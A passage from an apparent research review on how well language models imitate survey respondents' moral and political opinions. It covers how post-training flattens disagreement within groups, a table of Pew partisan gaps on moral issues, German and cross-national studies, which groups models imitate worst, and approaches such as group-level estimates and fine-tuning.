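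This argument applies better to post-training than to base-model training. Base-model training penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave the word that actually came next. The expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions, so always predicting the majority view would raise it. Post-training that only rewards preferred answers does not push the model to match those proportions, as Xiao and colleagues' work on preference collapse showed. If this kind of post-training is the cause, base models should preserve more disagreement than chatbots do. Li and colleagues chose to study chatbots because those are what the public uses.

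### How lost disagreement changes the gaps

A model that gives every member of a group the group's majority answer will also distort the differences between groups. The table uses the percentages of Republicans and Democrats who call a behaviour morally wrong in the Pew survey from the first section, and counts all other replies as "not wrong". The last column shows what the gap between the parties would be if everyone gave their party's majority answer.

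| | Republicans | Democrats | Real gap | Gap with majority answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 71% | 24% | 47 | 100 |
| Homosexuality | 59% | 20% | 39 | 100 |
| Viewing pornography | 65% | 39% | 26 | 100 |
| Death penalty | 20% | 48% | 28 | 0 |
| Doctor-assisted dying | 48% | 23% | 25 | 0 |
| Divorce | 33% | 13% | 20 | 0 |

The gap between the two groups becomes total where their majorities disagree and vanishes where they agree. No real model is this extreme, but the calculation may help reconcile some findings. Pew found exaggerated differences between groups, as did Jeoung and colleagues. According to Li and colleagues, Boelaert and colleagues found in 2025 that opinions varied much less between synthetic groups than between real ones. Both results can follow from the same loss of disagreement within groups, depending on the questions. A study of abortion would tend to find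 that models exaggerate the party divide, while a study of assisted dying might find that they miss it.

### Germany and other countries

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner and mostly about voting. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 study by von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, who used GPT-3.5 to imitate the 1,905 respondents of a 2017 German election survey. They wrote the prompts in German and gave 13 facts about each person, including age, education, income, ideology, party identification and views on immigration. They asked the model for each person's vote five times. GPT-3.5 did better than chance, but that is easy when the description includes the party someone identifies with. A vote also differs from a moral judgment, since two people can choose the same party and disagree about euthanasia.

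Münker's study of 19 countries and cultures did use moral questions, but its prompts named only the country, and one model's answers hardly changed in response. The European Social Survey would allow a better test. Researchers could give a model the traits of the 50,116 people in Wightman and colleagues' study and see whether the model's errors were larger for, say, religious Poles than for secular ones.

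### Whether the same groups fare worst

Models can sometimes imitate a group reasonably well even when their default answers fit it badly. Several models' default answers have been closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans', but the evidence on how well models imitate Republicans conflicts. Pew found larger errors for them, while Verasight found smaller ones. A partisan lean clearly can't explain models' errors for Black adults. The little evidence on older people suggests that models imitate them comparatively well.

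Religious people are the most likely to lose out in both ways. The SIMBENCH study of 45 models found that religious and ideological groups were the hardest to imitate, and the Moral Machine personas provide weak evidence of the same difficulty for very religious people. But the base models in OpinionQA were worse at imitating atheists than Protestants, so this difficulty may depend on post-training.

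### What works better

Interest in synthetic respondents grew after Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could reproduce patterns in Americans' votes and political attitudes from short first-person descriptions of real survey participants. Later results support a limited version of that claim. Pew's twins reproduced Democrats' approval of Trump to within three points. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that in the company's first test, synthetic answers to frequently asked political questions were within four points of the population's. But the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a national figure, so accuracy for the whole country is weak evidence of accuracy for the groups within it.

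Asking a model to estimate a group's overall opinion may work better than having it play the group's members one by one. Pew Research Center acknowledges that earlier research found such overall estimates generally more accurate. Pew simulated individual people because it wanted to compare subgroups consistently and see where the models failed. Some of the 12-point error may therefore come from the role-playing, and a model that imitates evangelicals badly might still be able to estimate roughly what share of them oppose assisted dying.

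Richer personal data did not fix the problems with Pew's twins, but most of the added answers concerned politics and society. Answers to several moral questions might be better predictors of another moral judgment. For example, someone's views on divorce and homosexuality probably predict their view of assisted dying better than their opinion of Social Security does.

Verasight tried the other obvious improvement, fine-tuning on real answers, in its second study and still reported difficulties. In the small-model experiments in the previous section, tuning on a group's answers strongly affected responses to the questions covered in training and had a weaker effect on others. The method may therefore need human answers on much the same subject, which would already show a good deal about what the group thinks.

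A person asking for advice has different needs from a pollster. In FaithfulBench, one line about the user's faith brought models' advice on Sunni Islam much closer to the tradition's teaching, and a Muslim who wants that teaching does not need an accurate distribution of other Muslims' opinions. The risk of a wrong assumption is greater for someone who mentions a trait only in passing. If a Republican woman asks about her pregnancy and the model assumes that she shares her party's majority view of abortion, it will be wrong about 29% of the time. She can correct it by stating her own view, but then the model no longer needs to infer that view from her party.
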